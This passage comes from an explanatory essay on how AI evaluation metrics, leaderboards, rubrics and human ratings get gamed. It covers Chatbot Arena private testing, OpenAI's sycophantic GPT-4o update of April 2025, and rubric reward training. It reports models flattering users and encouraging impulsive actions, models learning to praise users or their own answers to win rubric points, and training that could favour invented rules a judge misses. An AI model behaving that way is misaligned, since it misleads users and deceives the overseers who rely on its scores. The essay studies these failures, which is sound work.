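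| English-Icelandic | 63.2 | 77.6 | 4th |
| English-Japanese | 79.9 | 85.8 | 7th |
| English-Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 77.0 | Joint 12th |

The Arabic result probably has a different cause. Systems often wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, and a metric that doesn't check the dialect would not detect this. Several other systems also scored below 5, so the metrics had this flaw whether or not anyone had trained on them.

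Shy-hunyuan-MT was trained on metrics, but people still rated it the best of the small, openly available systems in ten language pairs. The human ratings had faults too. A closer check of the Serbian translations found that annotators had failed to flag nonexistent words and had marked some correct passages as errors.

### Gaming public rankings

Chatbot Arena ranks models by visitors' votes, so a developer can't train on the exact test the way a translation team can train on COMET. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that some large companies still had an advantage because they could privately test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release. They also estimated that a few companies received far more of the site's data than others and could use it for training.

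Private testing can raise a rating by luck alone. If 27 versions are equally good, the highest rating among them will be about two standard errors too high on average, or about 16 points if the standard error is 8 points.

The site's organisers disputed much of this. They said that any developer could test versions before release, and that the paper's simulation wrongly treated the versions as equally good. They also objected that the paper's largest estimate of the benefit from extra data came from an automated benchmark, not from votes on the site.

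Both sides are partly right. A company that tests 27 versions may find one that voters do like better, and that part of its lead will last. The part due to luck should shrink as people cast new votes after the release. But new votes can't correct the ranking if voters prefer the wrong qualities. Meta's highly ranked entry was an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the released version later ranked much lower. The shop would need to check that the model it buys is the one people voted on.

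### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a decision the company faced in April 2025, when it was preparing an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI had to decide whether to trust the update's good scores or its own testers' doubts.

The update combined several changes, including new ways to use user feedback, the model's memory of past conversations and more recent data. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked useful when tested separately.

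The combined model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, including tests of its behaviour. In an A/B test, a small share of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's pre-launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honest or sensible answers. The company decided to launch the model because users had responded well.

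The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call". It thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that users' feedback probably made the problem worse. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, give testers' impressions more weight, and block a launch because of qualitative signals even when the A/B results looked good.

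The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward because it also counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on a measure of approval. This resembles metric interference in translation, except that the clicks came from people.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the scores over the testers. The episode supports giving testers the power to delay a launch, but it is much weaker evidence for structured human evaluation, because the testers worked largely from impressions. They had not named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI also doesn't report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be harmless. The newsletter Interconnects notes that odd models are common during development and hard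 to diagnose.

A more structured test might have caught the problem. Testers could have sent the model messages in which the user was clearly wrong or planned something reckless, and recorded how often it agreed. But they would first have had to think of testing for sycophancy.

### Training on rubric scores

Rubrics might be harder to exploit because they reward specific content. If a rubric gives points for telling a customer what to do next, an assistant can't earn them just by sounding friendly. Developers have begun training models on rubric scores. The *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes a later translation model in the Hunyuan series, trained with a model judge that scores accuracy, fluency, consistency and cultural appropriateness separately. The developers combine the four scores into a single reward, so a gain on one can still make up for a loss on another.

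Early results from training on rubrics are encouraging but mixed. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that training on checklists gave better results on HealthBench than training on a judge's overall marks. But HealthBench also uses a model to apply rubrics, so the test resembled the training target. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), models learned to praise the user or their own answers. The researchers noticed this and added rules to penalise it, but a rubric can't penalise a fault that nobody has thought of.

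A penalty also works only if the judge detects the fault. The shop's rubric deducts 8 points for an invented rule. Suppose inventing one gains a reply 4 points, perhaps because it makes the explanation sound more complete. If the judge catches 90 per cent of invented rules, the expected penalty is 7.2 points, so training discourages them. If it catches only 40 per cent, the expected penalty is 3.2 points, less than the gain, so training encourages them. Training could also favour the inventions that the judge misses, so the detection rate may fall below the one measured beforehand.

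### People as targets

Gao, Schulman and Hilton mention an earlier case in which a robot hand, trained from human feedback to grasp a ball, learned only to appear to grasp it. The people judging it rewarded what they could see, so a scoring model that predicted their verdicts perfectly would have rewarded the same behaviour.

Language models can exploit human judgement in similar ways. Raters miss more factual errors in assertive texts, so training on their ratings could make a model sound more certain without making it more accurate. The evidence on flattery is less clear. People who compared altered replies did not favour the flattering ones, but ChatGPT users who clicked thumbs-up were rating replies to their own messages, and praise for their own plans may be more persuasive.

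Developers can reduce over-optimisation by regularly collecting new human judgements and retraining the scoring model on them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton calculate that the benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from one round to four helps as much as going from four to 16. The calculation relies on simplifying assumptions. New judgements also can't correct a mistake that the judges keep making.

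Structured evaluation offers some protection if it makes people check facts they would otherwise take on trust, such as the wording of the returns policy. The shop could also keep a separate panel whose marks it never uses for training. But if developers keep revising the assistant until the panel approves it, the panel's approval becomes a target too. If each faulty version has a 10 per cent chance of getting past the panel, there is a 52 per cent chance that at least one of seven will. The shop should record how many versions it has submitted and retest the one that passes, using new emails and different assessors.
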